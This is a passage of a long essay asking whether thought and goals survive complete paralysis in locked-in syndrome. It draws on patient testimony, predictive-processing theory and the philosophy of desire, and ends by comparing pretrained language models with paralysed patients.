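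The care home often put him in front of repeats of *Barney*, a children's programme that he hated. He later decided that he wanted some control over his day, so he taught himself to tell the time from the way shadows moved across the room and worked out how long he had to wait until his father came to take him home. Knowing this evidently mattered to him, even though it did not bring his father any sooner. He also made up intricate stories about the ants on the floor.

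A stranger once smiled at him through a car window, and this made him want to keep going. The smile was not a response to anything he had done, so it did not restore the link between his intentions and their effects. His reaction fits better with the reformulated hypothesis of Silvoni and colleagues, in which a patient's relationships also help keep thought going. It fits equally well with the ordinary observation that kindness helps people in despair.

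His case differs from CLIS in ALS because his brain was recovering, while ALS tends to do more damage over time. He may have started to think and plan again because his brain healed, regardless of what effects his thoughts had. He also says that some of his carers abused him for more than ten years, which could explain much of the numbness and despair without extinction.

Tavalaro's and Pistorius's accounts are still the best testimony against the claim that all thought stops, because both describe years of memories, fantasies and reasoning. They are also evidence against the claim that people lose their goals if nobody responds to them for long enough. By the simple learning rule, years with so little reward should have left those goals very weak. But both people could still move a little, so a defender of the claim can say that their intentions never entirely stopped having effects. Their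 accounts are not evidence for or against the most modest claim, that people in CLIS cannot learn to control a brain signal.

### People who recovered from paralysis

A brainstem stroke can make a conscious person appear comatose at first. According to Rush University Medical Center's *Life After Locked-In*, some people go undiagnosed for days or weeks. Kate Adamson, an American who recovered from such a stroke, heard everything the staff said in intensive care while she appeared unresponsive. Her husband discovered that she could answer by blinking, according to VUMC News' *Kate Adamson, Medical Social Worker, is being written about* (2023).

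Longreads' *Life With Locked-In Syndrome* (2026) describes how another patient, a Briton named Bram, decided to make contact. He heard his father plead with the doctors that any sign of life meant there was hope. He realised that he had to show he was conscious, and that his eyelids were his only means of doing it. A doctor eventually spotted the movement and set him a test, in which Bram had to give the same signal at the name of the street where he lived. Bram had formed a goal and worked out how to achieve it before his doctors knew he was conscious.

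Jake Haendel lost his ability to communicate to a disease that damaged the connections between his brain and his muscles. He later wrote that he "could do nothing except listen" and see whatever was directly in front of him, according to Hot Air's *Is anybody in there?* (2020). He kept a clear sense of who he was, but he was terrified that the isolation would be permanent, so he must still have been thinking ahead.

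Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, can paralyse people more completely. Most patients recover. The disease usually spares the brain, so a severe case is in some ways a longer version of the drug experiments. *Deefferentation and deafferentation in fulminant polyneuropathy* (Young, 2003) discusses two patients whose paralysis was so complete that they seemed brain-dead.

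Both patients later remembered little of their illness, but this does not show that they had stopped thinking. Young suggests that sedatives, infection, lack of sleep and stress hormones may have interfered with their memories. They may also have had hallucinations that they forgot or were too embarrassed to mention. The disease had probably damaged most of their sensory nerves, so they may have had little to remember apart from light through their closed eyelids.

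Other patients remember a lot, but much of it never happened. The review *Patients' Dreams and Unreal Experiences During Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Hospitalization* includes a 2005 study by Cochen and colleagues of 139 people with Guillain-Barré syndrome in intensive care. Of these patients, 31% had mental changes, compared with 16% of 55 intensive-care patients with other conditions. Among the Guillain-Barré patients with mental changes, 19% had unusually vivid dreams, 30% had illusions, such as a feeling that their body was tilting, 60% had hallucinations, and 70% had delusions, mostly that someone meant them harm.

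The hallucinations often began as soon as the patients closed their eyes. Seven patients who hallucinated had their sleep monitored for at least one night, and most of them passed straight from waking into REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The researchers concluded that the patients were dreaming while partly awake. The mental changes lasted a median of eight days and disappeared while the patients were still in intensive care.

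These experiences count against the broadest version of the hypothesis, at least over days and weeks, because the patients still had thoughts while severely paralysed. They are weaker evidence that goals survive, because hallucinations are involuntary. A man who believes that the nurses are plotting against him presumably wants to get away, but the study did not record what the patients wanted. Many of them were also far from completely paralysed, and some did not need a ventilator.

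The dreams suggest another reason a patient might fail a BCI test. If sleep and waking mix in CLIS as they do in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a patient could be absorbed in a vivid dream while a researcher asks whether Berlin is the capital of France, and would score at chance despite thinking.

### Who lives to tell the story

All these witnesses described their thoughts after they could communicate again, in some cases many years later. Tavalaro talked to Meyer about 20 years after Kraat's first visit. She said her isolation had lasted six years, and her psychologist agreed. But one medical report put it at about a year and another at nine, and relatives' estimates ranged from one year to six. Because these estimates differ by years, nobody can be sure whether her mind was "blank" for an afternoon or for months.

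Pistorius's account also varies. In his talk he says he had no hope, but a few minutes later he says he hoped someone would notice he had come back to life. He was probably describing different times. The Christian Science Monitor's *12 years invisible* names hope as one of three things that helped him survive. A short retelling can easily turn years of changing moods into a single state of mind.

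Memories of events are easier to check than memories of thoughts. Pistorius remembers his mother saying that he should die, and she remembers saying it when she thought he could not hear. Unless he learned of it from her later, he heard and understood her at the time. No one can confirm in the same way what he thought about it afterwards.

The larger problem is that people whose goals had faded would rarely be able to say so. Kraat discovered Tavalaro because Tavalaro looked up at her and then chose to answer. Suppose 100 people are conscious but unnoticed, and half of them stop trying to communicate. If staff discover 20 of the 50 who keep trying but only two of the 50 who have stopped, 20 of the 22 people who can tell their story never gave up. Readers would conclude that giving up is rare, although half of the group did it.

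Journalists then choose which survivors to write about. The reporter who profiled Haendel for The Guardian was looking for a compelling personal story and found him through a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Someone who remembered almost nothing of being locked in would be less likely to start such a session or attract a reporter.

People in CLIS from ALS have contributed almost none of this testimony. They do not regain their movements, so they can describe the experience only through a working device. The German man with the implant had one, but he spelled too slowly to write a long account of it.

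Researchers could ask the next person who learns to spell in CLIS a few short questions about the months when they could not communicate, such as whether they made plans and whether they ever stopped making them. It would be best to ask early, before memories fade, and to include details that relatives can check, such as who visited and what they talked about. A patient who correctly remembers what her brother told her in March was awake and listening that day. If she also remembers what she wanted to say back, she probably still had goals, even though she could not reply.

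## Whether a predicting mind needs to act

People in CLIS may still hear, see or feel what happens around them, but they cannot act in response. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind can exist in this condition. The claim that a mind needs action may mean that a creature must act to acquire a mind, that it must continue acting to keep one, or that it must be acting whenever it perceives or thinks.

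The drug experiments stop a healthy person's movements for a few minutes, so they test whether a mind needs movement to think at that moment. Patients with ALS can be paralysed for years, so their cases test whether a mind needs movement to last. None of the clinical cases tests whether a mind needs movement to develop in the first place, since even Martin Pistorius had moved normally for 12 years before he fell ill. To test that, researchers would need someone completely paralysed from birth, like the child Birbaumer imagined on a stretcher.

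### Perception as a bodily skill

Sensorimotor theorists tie perception to what a body can do. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, writes that "perceiving is a way of acting", and gives the example of a blind person who gets to know a cluttered room by tapping around it. On this view, sight works in much the same way. Someone looking at a table knows, without putting it into words, how the view would change if they leaned to one side. Noë holds that perceiving is the skilful use of this practical knowledge.

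If perceiving is literally bodily action, a person cannot perceive while their body is unable to act. But surgical patients who wake up under a paralysing drug do perceive, and so did healthy volunteers given one. Aizawa (2019) argues in *Is perceiving bodily action?* that paralysis research challenges this claim strongly, and that other philosophers have underestimated the challenge. The drug cases are better evidence here than CLIS because researchers can be surer that the paralysis is complete.

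A defender of Noë can reply that people can have a skill without exercising it. A pianist with both arms in plaster still knows how to play, and a paralysed person may still know how things would look if they moved. This answers the objection but gives up much of the theory. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, quote Noë's view that perception partly consists in "our possession and exercise of bodily skills". The reply requires only possession. Action may still have been needed to acquire the skill, but perceiving is no longer something the body does.

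The defender could instead count trying to move as exercise, and paralysed volunteers could certainly try. But if perceiving requires trying, and long paralysis extinguishes all trying, then long paralysis should end perception too. Birbaumer's group instead expected patients to keep taking in information after they had stopped forming intentions.

*Experiential blindness revisited* defends a stronger thesis, that ongoing movement and sensation limit what a person perceives. A completely paralysed person has no ongoing movement, so this thesis cannot be defended by distinguishing between having a skill and using it. Some evidence does support the thesis, such as the case of a volunteer with paralysed eyes who could read only a few words in the middle of a sentence. Movement clearly affects what people perceive, but it does not follow that movement is part of perceiving.

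According to Thompson and Cosmelli, the philosopher Ned Block objects that Noë confuses what causes an experience with what the experience consists of. Block argues that if the right pattern of brain activity occurred, the experience would occur too, whatever the body was doing.

### A living body that cannot move

Thompson and Cosmelli answer Block by working out what it would take to keep a brain alive in a vat. The brain would need fluid to float in, a pump, and a blood supply that delivered more oxygen and glucose wherever its cells became active. All this equipment would have to adjust constantly to the brain's activity. They argue that such a vat would be a substitute body. By this standard, a person in CLIS is far from being a brain in a vat, even though a machine does their breathing.

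Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome*, apply a similar view, called enactivism, to paralysis. They describe the body as an autonomous system, roughly one that keeps itself going, and do not equate embodiment with movement. They describe cognition as sense-making, roughly that things matter to a creature as good or bad for it. A locked-in woman's body still regulates its temperature, and being cold still matters to her. They also hold that some forms of agency survive paralysis. In their view, sensorimotor theories either fail to explain thinking in LIS or give the body a role only in the person's past. The second criticism applies to Noë's theory if a person only has to possess the skill rather than use it.

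This view is hard to test. Every patient in this research has a living body, so a patient who thinks while paralysed is not a counterexample. A thinking brain without a body would be one, but an enactivist could call whatever kept the brain alive a substitute body. The view would be easier to test if its defenders said in advance how much a body must regulate itself to support thought. They could then predict, for example, that patients who can no longer regulate their own blood pressure or temperature will think less well than equally paralysed patients who can.

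The claim about agency is easier to test, provided that agency includes forming intentions. Enactivism then predicts that a patient in CLIS who stays awake and comfortable, with a healthy brain, will keep this form of agency despite paralysis, while the extinction hypothesis predicts that the patient will lose all goal-directed thought. The German man who learned to spell with an implant supports enactivism here, at least for the first months of CLIS.

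### One error and two ways to remove it

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its sensory input and reducing the errors in those predictions. In its simplest form, the error is

$$\varepsilon = s - g(\mu)$$

Here *s* is the sensory input, *μ* is the brain's estimate of how things are, and *g* is its model of the input that state of affairs would produce. Clark's *Embodied Prediction* likewise describes the error as the original information minus the prediction.

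If a woman expects to be alone and hears footsteps, perception can remove the error by changing what she believes (*μ*), so that she now thinks someone has come in. Action removes it by changing what she senses (*s*). According to active inference, the part of the theory that deals with movement, an intention to move is a prediction of how the movement will feel.

Suppose she intends to lift her hand 10 centimetres. For simplicity, let *g*(*μ*) = *μ*. Her brain predicts the sensation of a hand at 10 centimetres, but the hand is lying on the bed, so *ε* = 0 − 10 = −10. *Action Prevents Error* (Vance, 2017) explains that in active inference, motor neurons compare the prediction with feedback from the muscle, and the mismatch drives a reflex that moves the limb. The hand rises until *s* is 10 and the error is zero.

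But her brain could also remove the error by lowering *μ* to zero, in which case the hand would never move. Vance calls this the action/revision problem and quotes the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who had earlier written that the system "could just adjust" its prediction. If her brain did both in full, the hand would rise to 10 while the prediction fell to zero, and the error would be +10 instead of −10.

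The usual solution relies on precision, which is how reliable the brain expects a signal to be. To move, the brain must briefly give little weight to the evidence that the body is still. Vance criticises this solution and proposes a different account of movement.

### What the equation implies for complete paralysis

In complete paralysis the hand cannot rise, so *s* stays at zero and only *μ* can change. A prediction of one's own movement is then corrected by experience instead of fulfilled by action. What follows is a derivation from the theory, not a claim taken from Hohwy, Clark or Vance. If each correction removes a fraction *κ* of the error, then

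$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \kappa\,(s - \mu), \qquad \mu_n = (1-\kappa)^n\,\mu_0 \quad \text{when } s = 0$$

With *κ* = 0.1, the predicted movement falls from 10 centimetres to about 3.5 after ten corrections and to 0.05 after fifty. These corrections follow the simple learning rule from the extinction hypothesis, with sensory input in place of reward and predicted movement in place of response strength.

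But the two rules work on different timescales. The brain might make fifty corrections during one attempt to move, and the woman could still form the same intention an hour later. Anything like extinction would also require her to learn from one attempt to the next.

Hohwy's *The self-evidencing brain* describes a way this could happen. He treats possible courses of action, which he calls policies, as beliefs that the brain ranks by probability. For example, a person who wants to visit a museum could walk through the park and expect trees and joggers, or along the main road and expect cars and shoppers. If the locked-in woman tries to lift her hand and never again feels the sensation she expects, that policy should fall in the ranking, and eventually she should stop choosing it.

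How quickly it falls depends on how she interprets the failures. If her brain remembers a million successful hand movements and adds each failure to that record, then at 20 attempts a day the failures would take about 137 years to equal the successes. If she instead concludes that she is paralysed, it might fall in a single morning. The equation therefore does not predict how long the decline would take.

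The derivation and the hypothesis also differ on what keeps an intention going. In operant learning, a useful result sustains it, but in the derivation the expected sensation is enough, even if it is useless. For example, if a light seems to move when a drug-paralysed volunteer tries to look sideways, that would partly confirm the volunteer's prediction.

If the woman cannot feel her hand at all, her brain has no reliable evidence that the hand is lying still, so it should give the error very little weight. With *κ* = 0.001, about 95% of the prediction would remain after fifty corrections. Patients who have lost feeling in a hand should therefore keep producing the signal of an attempted movement for longer than patients who can feel that the hand has not moved. Ideomotor theory suggests the opposite, because in that theory ideas of action are formed from the felt effects of movement.

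The German man and the woman who used an implant for seven years fit the derivation quite well. Their brains still responded when someone else moved or touched the hand, but their own attempts to move it no longer produced a usable signal. The tone then gave the man a new input that he could change. But ALS could have destroyed the relevant cells in both patients. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare patients with similar brain damage but different amounts of sensation.

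Cole (2007), in *The phenomenology of agency and intention in the face of paralysis*, finds that some people who have lost movement or sensation through injury, stroke or disease can regain a sense of agency despite the paralysis. A steady decline is therefore not the only possible result, though these people can often still move other parts of the body, which may help.

The derivation also depends on active inference being right. Vance would combine predictive processing with optimal control theory, in which the brain sends the muscles a command and keeps a copy of it, called an efference copy. A command is not a prediction, so a sensory error does not correct it directly. The woman's brain would learn that the command no longer lifts her hand, but whether she stopped sending it would depend on what she wanted and how much effort trying took. The argument would then need a premise about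 reward, as Birbaumer's did from the start.

### Why planning can survive

Even if the derivation is correct, it applies only to intentions to move, not to goal-directed thought in general. Most of what a person predicts does not depend on their own movements. If the woman expects a nurse to bring a blanket at ten and the nurse does, there is no prediction error to correct.

She can also keep her knowledge of what movement would do. She may believe that if she lifted her hand, the blanket would slide off it. As Vance points out, such a conditional is false only if the hand would rise without the expected sensation. A hand that never rises cannot disprove it, so she can go on using such knowledge to imagine and plan. Noë thinks perception requires this same kind of knowledge.

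Vance describes a proposal by another philosopher, Shea, that the brain cannot revise some of its predictions about the body, such as those about blood sugar. On this view, when blood sugar falls too low, the brain can remove the prediction error only by raising blood sugar. If the same is true of warmth, a cold woman in CLIS cannot remove the error by no longer expecting warmth, so she may still want a blanket after she stops trying to reach for it.

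It is also unclear whether active inference covers purely mental work. Metzinger (2017), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, points out that doing a sum or trying to recall an event involves no limb movement and no sensory input for a movement to change. Metzinger suggests that the brain predicts how much it will learn from a piece of thinking, and controls the connections between its own regions accordingly. A completely paralysed person could still do this and find out whether the prediction was right, so paralysis is no reason to think this process would stop.

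Hohwy's museum example is the best argument for extending the derivation to planning. In his account, intending to go to the museum means predicting the sights and sounds of being there, so someone who can never get there would presumably have to give up the prediction. But a prediction about next Saturday does not conflict with what a person senses today, and other people can make it come true. When the German man wrote that he wanted to come to a barbecue, his family could take him. The goals most at risk are those that only the person's own body could achieve, such as playing the guitar again.

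### Whether the mind ends at the senses

Hohwy concludes more generally from the equation that the mind is an inferring system enclosed behind a sensory boundary. The brain can compare only predicted input with received input, so it has to infer everything else, including the position of the person's own arms and legs. A woman's hand is therefore outside the boundary, just as her phone is. Acting is another way to reduce the difference between input and prediction, and the hand is the equipment used to do it.

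If Hohwy is right, complete paralysis takes away one way of reducing error but leaves the mind in place at that moment. The implications for keeping a mind over time are less clear, because he thinks the brain has to reduce error on average and over the long run. A woman in CLIS who hears footsteps cannot turn her head to see who has come in. She can listen more closely, which some philosophers would call a form of inner action, but otherwise she has to wait for the visitor to speak. Over the years she may form false beliefs that a single glance would have corrected.

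Hohwy gives this kind of testing a large role in *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026). He describes a highly active mind that varies its model of the world to draw feedback from the body and its surroundings, which he says leaves each of us in "profound epistemic solitude". A person in CLIS is much more alone, because they receive information but can't act to obtain it. The theory gives some reason to expect their model of the world to become less accurate, but no reason to expect them to lose it.

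Clark uses the same mathematics to argue that action is central. He says the brain predicts in order to be ready to act, and that people act to select their next input and to keep themselves fed, warm and watered. This may well explain why animals evolved brains that predict. But a system can keep working when it can't serve its purpose, as a fire alarm does when the doors are locked, so the explanation doesn't show that a brain must be able to act in order to predict.

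One of Clark's own illustrations involves a predictor that cannot act on its predictions. One player describes from memory a room that only the other player can see, and the other player speaks up only when something is wrong. The first player says there are yellow flowers on the table, hears an objection, tries red, and hears none. The first player now has a correct description without having seen or touched the flowers. The game does not show that someone could learn what flowers are this way, because the first player had been in the room before. People in CLIS likewise have decades of experience to draw on.

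Clark also disputes the boundary of the mind, which he thinks is neither unique nor fixed in living agents. Both philosophers rely on a statistical concept called a Markov blanket. The Brains Blog's *The Markov Blanketed Mind* explains that a system's internal states affect the outside world only through active states, and the world affects them only through sensory states. In CLIS, the sensory route remains at least partly open, while the active route is closed or nearly so. An implant opens a new active route, and one could ask whether the boundary of the patient's mind has expanded to include the computer.

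Walter (2009), in *Locked-in syndrome, bci, and a confusion*, denies that a BCI extends a patient's mind in this way. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* warns against settling such questions with statistics alone, because philosophers often confuse a tool for drawing inferences with the physical boundary of an agent. The extinction hypothesis does not depend on whether the speller was part of the German man's mind, because he had to want goulash soup before he could spell it in either case.

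### Creatures that want things and never act

In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and fascinated by the local weather. They have thoughts, emotions and desires, but are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" (quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018). A Weather Watcher may long for sunshine, but has no tendency to do anything about it.

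Strawson was arguing against the idea that wanting something means being disposed to act to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls this the most widely held theory of desire. If the Weather Watchers are conceivable, the theory cannot be a definition of wanting. In *‘Mental’*, a chapter of the same book, Strawson counts a being as mental if and only if it is capable of experience, regardless of what it can do.

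Strawson's story does not show that such creatures could exist. He stipulates that they understand they live in a world of objects in space, so he does not have to explain how they could have learned this without moving. Birbaumer likewise only asserts his claim about the child on the stretcher, so neither thought experiment is evidence about how a mind develops.

People in CLIS differ from the Weather Watchers because a paralysed person is still an agent with dispositions to act, as Milligan (2007) argues in *Whimsical Desires*. Milligan adds that paralysis is frustrating partly because these dispositions lead to nothing. Strawson requires that the conditions that trigger a disposition not include turning the thing into an agent. Otherwise, even a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud an opera. The German man's implant meets this requirement because he was already an agent, and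 the implant only gave him a way to act on his wishes.

Milligan also gives grief as an example of wanting that does not depend on results. Bereaved people want the dead person back, although they know that nothing they do can help. Under the simple learning rule, a wish that never has any effect should soon vanish, but grief can last for years. Grief often weakens with time, so the example does not rule out a slow decline in wishes that have no effect.

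If the extinction hypothesis were true, a patient would lose the disposition to act as well as the ability, and so become more like one of Strawson's Weather Watchers, who have neither. Whether the patient still wanted anything would depend on what desire is. The action-based theory implies that they would want nothing. Strawson instead links desire to pleasure and displeasure, so a patient who felt pleased when a blanket arrived could still have wanted it. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers defeat the action-based theory but thinks Strawson gives little argument for his alternative.

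The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a theory by Timothy Schroeder, in which to want something is to use the thought of it to drive learning from rewards. On this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires. A patient with complete locked-in syndrome who no longer tried to do anything could therefore still want warmth, as long as getting a blanket still affected what their brain learned.

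McGinn, in *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism*, goes further and suggests that a mental state could exist without its usual effects on the rest of the mind, which he calls mental paralysis. A patient who felt thirsty but never thought of asking for water would come close to this. Such a patient would still benefit from a drink but would fail every BCI test that requires an intention to answer.

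## AI systems that predict without acting

No clinical case can show whether a mind could develop without ever acting. Language models, which are programs that predict text, come closer to testing this because during pretraining, the first stage of their training, their outputs don't affect the inputs they receive.

### Learning from a text that never answers

In pretraining, a computer works through a huge collection of text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. According to *RLP* (2025), this is the standard way to pretrain a language model. The error is

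$$L = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where *x*ₜ is the token that follows. Suppose the text reads "The nurse brought a blanket", and after the first four words the model gives "blanket" a probability of 0.2. The error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the model had given "blanket" a probability of 0.9, the error would have been only 0.1.

The program then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the error smaller. If it could adjust the score *z* of each token directly, the rule would be

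$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \eta\,(y_i - p_i)$$

where *p* is the token's probability, *y* is 1 for the token that followed and 0 for all the others, and *η* is the learning rate. The score of "blanket" rises in proportion to 0.8. If the model had given "glass" a probability of 0.5, the score of "glass" falls in proportion to 0.5.

This rule has the same form as the simple learning rule for extinction, but in operant learning the consequence depends on what the learner does. Here the next word is "blanket" whatever the model predicts, because someone has already written the sentence. In active inference terms, the model can reduce its error only by changing its predictions, not its input. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) points out that this gives a model no incentive to represent the consequences of its outputs, or even to recognise which text is its own.

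### Later training and use

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is much closer to operant learning. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) notes that such training also makes the model less faithful to its original data, so its probabilities no longer simply describe how people write. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about an international scientific review, reports that AI improvements increasingly come from training after pretraining.

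AI agents in 2026 search websites, run code and read the results before choosing their next step. Even a simple chatbot affects its own input, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

| Situation | What the model receives next | Does its output affect this? | Do its weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of an existing text | No | Yes |
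| Reinforcement learning | A score, and often the results of its actions | Yes | Yes |
| Estimating how likely a finished text is | The next token of that text | No | No |
| Working as an agent | Results of its actions and replies from people | Yes | Usually not |

Pure prediction is a stage of training or one way of using a model. Most of the AI systems that people use do more than predict.

Some methods fall between prediction and action. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out its reasoning before it guesses the next token, and it gets a reward if the guess is right. Nothing it writes can change the text it is predicting, but its reasoning affects whether the guess is right, as when someone does a sum in their head and then checks the answer.

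Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether training after pretraining changes how a model responds to its own writing. They measured how uncertain Llama-3.1-70B was about each next token as it read answers to 20 questions, some written by itself and some by four other models. The version with this further training was less uncertain when it read its own answers than when it read the other models' answers. The version with only pretraining showed almost no difference, but the comparison was not quite fair, because the answers treated as its own were written by the further-trained version.

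A fairer test used four successive versions of another model, OLMo-3, each of which read text it had written. The pretrained version again showed essentially no difference. A difference appeared after developers trained the model to imitate example answers, though only when the text was formatted as an assistant's reply. After later training, including reinforcement learning, the difference also appeared in other formats.

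Imitating fixed examples gives a model no experience of consequences, so such experience cannot have first produced the difference. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that extra training on answers may simply make a model more confident about text in its usual style. They tested models well behind the best of 2026, using simple questions, so their findings may not hold for agents that spend hours acting and reading the results.

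They also found that Llama could often report when someone else had supplied the opening words of its answer, by comparing those words with a record of the topic it had been about to choose. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of produced text against prior intentions. The brain's use of an efference copy is a rough parallel.

### The case that passive prediction falls short

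Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generating meaning* that pretraining leaves out something essential to understanding. Andy Clark, who thinks that brains predict in order to act, is a co-author. Like generative AI, living things build models that predict their input, but they also have to predict and control the effects of their own actions. Acting lets them keep testing their models against the world. The paper's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), add that purposeful interaction gives living things "a sense of mattering" on which their later knowledge rests.

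One reason to think testing matters is the difference between seeing and doing, which *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) calls a fundamental barrier for language models. Imagine a ward of 100 patients, 20 of whom are cold. Nurses give extra blankets to 18 of the cold patients and eight of the others. The ward's records then show that 18 of the 26 patients with extra blankets are cold (69%), compared with two of the 74 without (3%). Someone who saw only these records might conclude that blankets make people cold. They could correct this mistake by giving out blankets at random. In symbols, *P*(cold | blanket) is high, but *P*(cold | do(blanket)), the probability that a patient is cold after someone deliberately gives them a blanket, is low.

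This is a good objection to learning from figures alone, but written text also contains explanations and reports of experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested how much a system can learn from records of others' experiments. They built small artificial worlds with five variables, some of which affected others. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. A second program learned only by imitating records of what the expert did.

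In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the second program could make changes itself. It found the new connection by experiment and used it to achieve nearly the best possible score. Strategies based only on correlations matched the expert's choices less closely.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model that had only been pretrained. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could do this for a feature that had never been the right answer in its four worked examples, but only if those examples included explanations or reasoning.

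These results show that a system can learn how to experiment without having acted, at least in small, simple worlds. But the second program had to make changes during the test, and the records came from an expert that had acted, so the results do not show that a system can discover causes without ever acting. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that motivation and an understanding of causes require a connection between symbols and the world, but prediction does not. They think that understanding causes also requires interaction, though not a body, so an agent that worked only on the internet could achieve it. Lampinen's results suggest that much of the learning can come before the interaction.

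A follow-up paper, *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI learns in the wrong order. People learn to handle cups before they learn the word "fragile", while developers often start with a language model and add vision and movement later.

Some of the paper's own evidence suggests that action is not the source of everything a brain knows. When researchers immobilised a tiny worm, its brain activity still passed through seven patterns that normally accompany movements such as crawling forward or turning. Brain cells that help animals find their way can also be active before an animal has explored anywhere. Pezzulo and colleagues think action then fits these ready-made patterns to the world. But the patterns evolved in animals whose ancestors moved, so these animals are not examples of minds that arose without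 any action.

By 2026 the group had become less certain that passive training must fail. The follow-up paper says it is unclear whether such training will reach a fundamental limit, and that active and passive learning might produce similar representations of some things, such as space. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) finds that language models do more than match surface patterns in text, but still have a strong tendency to produce whatever sounds plausible.

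### The case that the difference is one of degree

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) replies directly to the argument in *Generating meaning*. It says that a language model's passivity is "mostly a matter of degree", because the model's outputs affect the world. People publish text that models write and carry out plans that models suggest. Some of the results end up on the internet, where developers collect text to train the next model.

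According to Kulveit and colleagues, the main thing language models lacked in 2023 was a quick way to perceive the effects of their outputs. A person who reaches for a cup sees their hand move at once, whereas a model's output might affect a successor's training a year later. Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to shorten this delay by training models on conversations with users, and eventually by updating them continuously. They predicted that closing the loop between output and perception would make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

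The first part of this argument is convincing, but a route from output to later input is not enough for active inference. Suppose a model predicts that a fashion will spread, people read the prediction and follow the fashion, and the next model trains on their posts. The posts may then be easier to predict, but the training program only adjusts the new model to fit them and does not reward either model for having brought them about. A drive to make predictions come true would need a further process that favoured models whose outputs had this effect, such as developers repeatedly keeping the models with the lowest error.

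AI agents now receive the results of their actions within seconds, but this feedback usually changes only the text in their context and not their weights. Kulveit and colleagues had counted such feedback as a minimal version of the loop between acting and observing the results.

### Chalmers on thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, asks whether a being that had never been able to sense anything could think. Such a being, which he calls a pure thinker, would have no sight, no feeling of a body and no mental images. He begins with one that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

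Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that what we can conceive is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons, including the theory that all thinking partly consists of bodily action. He finds it plausible that some thinking depends on the body, but much less plausible that all of it does. He says that arithmetic, for example, may require mental action but probably doesn't require the ability to move.

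A pure thinker could also think about itself, about causes and about the possible structure of an outside world, but it could not fully grasp what red looks like or what it is to dance. If it could exchange text, it could learn about particular people and places from what others wrote. Chalmers says language models are not typical pure thinkers, because they have inputs and outputs. He says a lack of senses would not by itself prevent them from thinking, though he does not claim that they do think.

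His argument is about what is possible, so it does not show that pretraining produces thought. He also thinks that a human born without senses would very probably never learn to think. He counts desire as a kind of thinking, but his main examples are judgements. A being that could prove theorems might still want nothing, so even if he is right, goal-directed thought might need something more.

Chalmers also distinguishes between never having had senses and losing them. Someone who lost every sense might still have thoughts that depended on earlier experience. People in CLIS are in a similar position with action, because they could act before they lost the ability.

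### Comparing a language model with a person in CLIS

A person in CLIS and a model in pretraining both receive input that they can hardly influence. The resemblance does not go much further.

The German man who learned to spell with an implant had acted for more than 30 years before he entered CLIS. When he asked to come to a barbecue, he could draw on memories of eating, talking and going out with his family. A pretrained model has only text about barbecues, but people who went to them wrote that text, so the model still learns from records of other people's actions.

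The extinction hypothesis also requires that the system keep learning. A patient's brain can change every time an attempt fails, but developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model it did well in a chat does not affect its weights. In the simple learning rule, α is then 0, so the response never weakens. A model with fixed weights could write a million unread messages and be just as likely to write the next one. Within one long task, a record of repeated failures might lead it to stop trying, but a new task would start without that record.

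This would change if models kept learning while people used them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes systems in which training and use are one continuous process. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) still treats the best way to achieve this as an open question.

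Even a model that kept learning might not show extinction. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the program compares each score with the group's average. In simplified form,

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

where *r* is an answer's score and *r̄* is the average. An answer becomes more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every answer scores zero, every *A* is zero and the scores change nothing. Unlike the rat at its lever, this model would carry on as before. Other kinds of reinforcement learning keep a running estimate of the expected reward, and these could produce a decline more like the rat's.

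Patients also have bodies, and feeling cold may be enough to keep a woman in CLIS wanting a blanket. Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) write that living things have needs and goals from the start, whereas developers typically give AI systems goals later. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism. If he is right, a language model cannot feel cold, though a patient may. His view is disputed, but patients and language models still differ in their needs even if he is wrong. ALS can also destroy the brain tissue that supports thought, as it probably did in the two Lyon patients, and nothing in pretraining corresponds to this damage.

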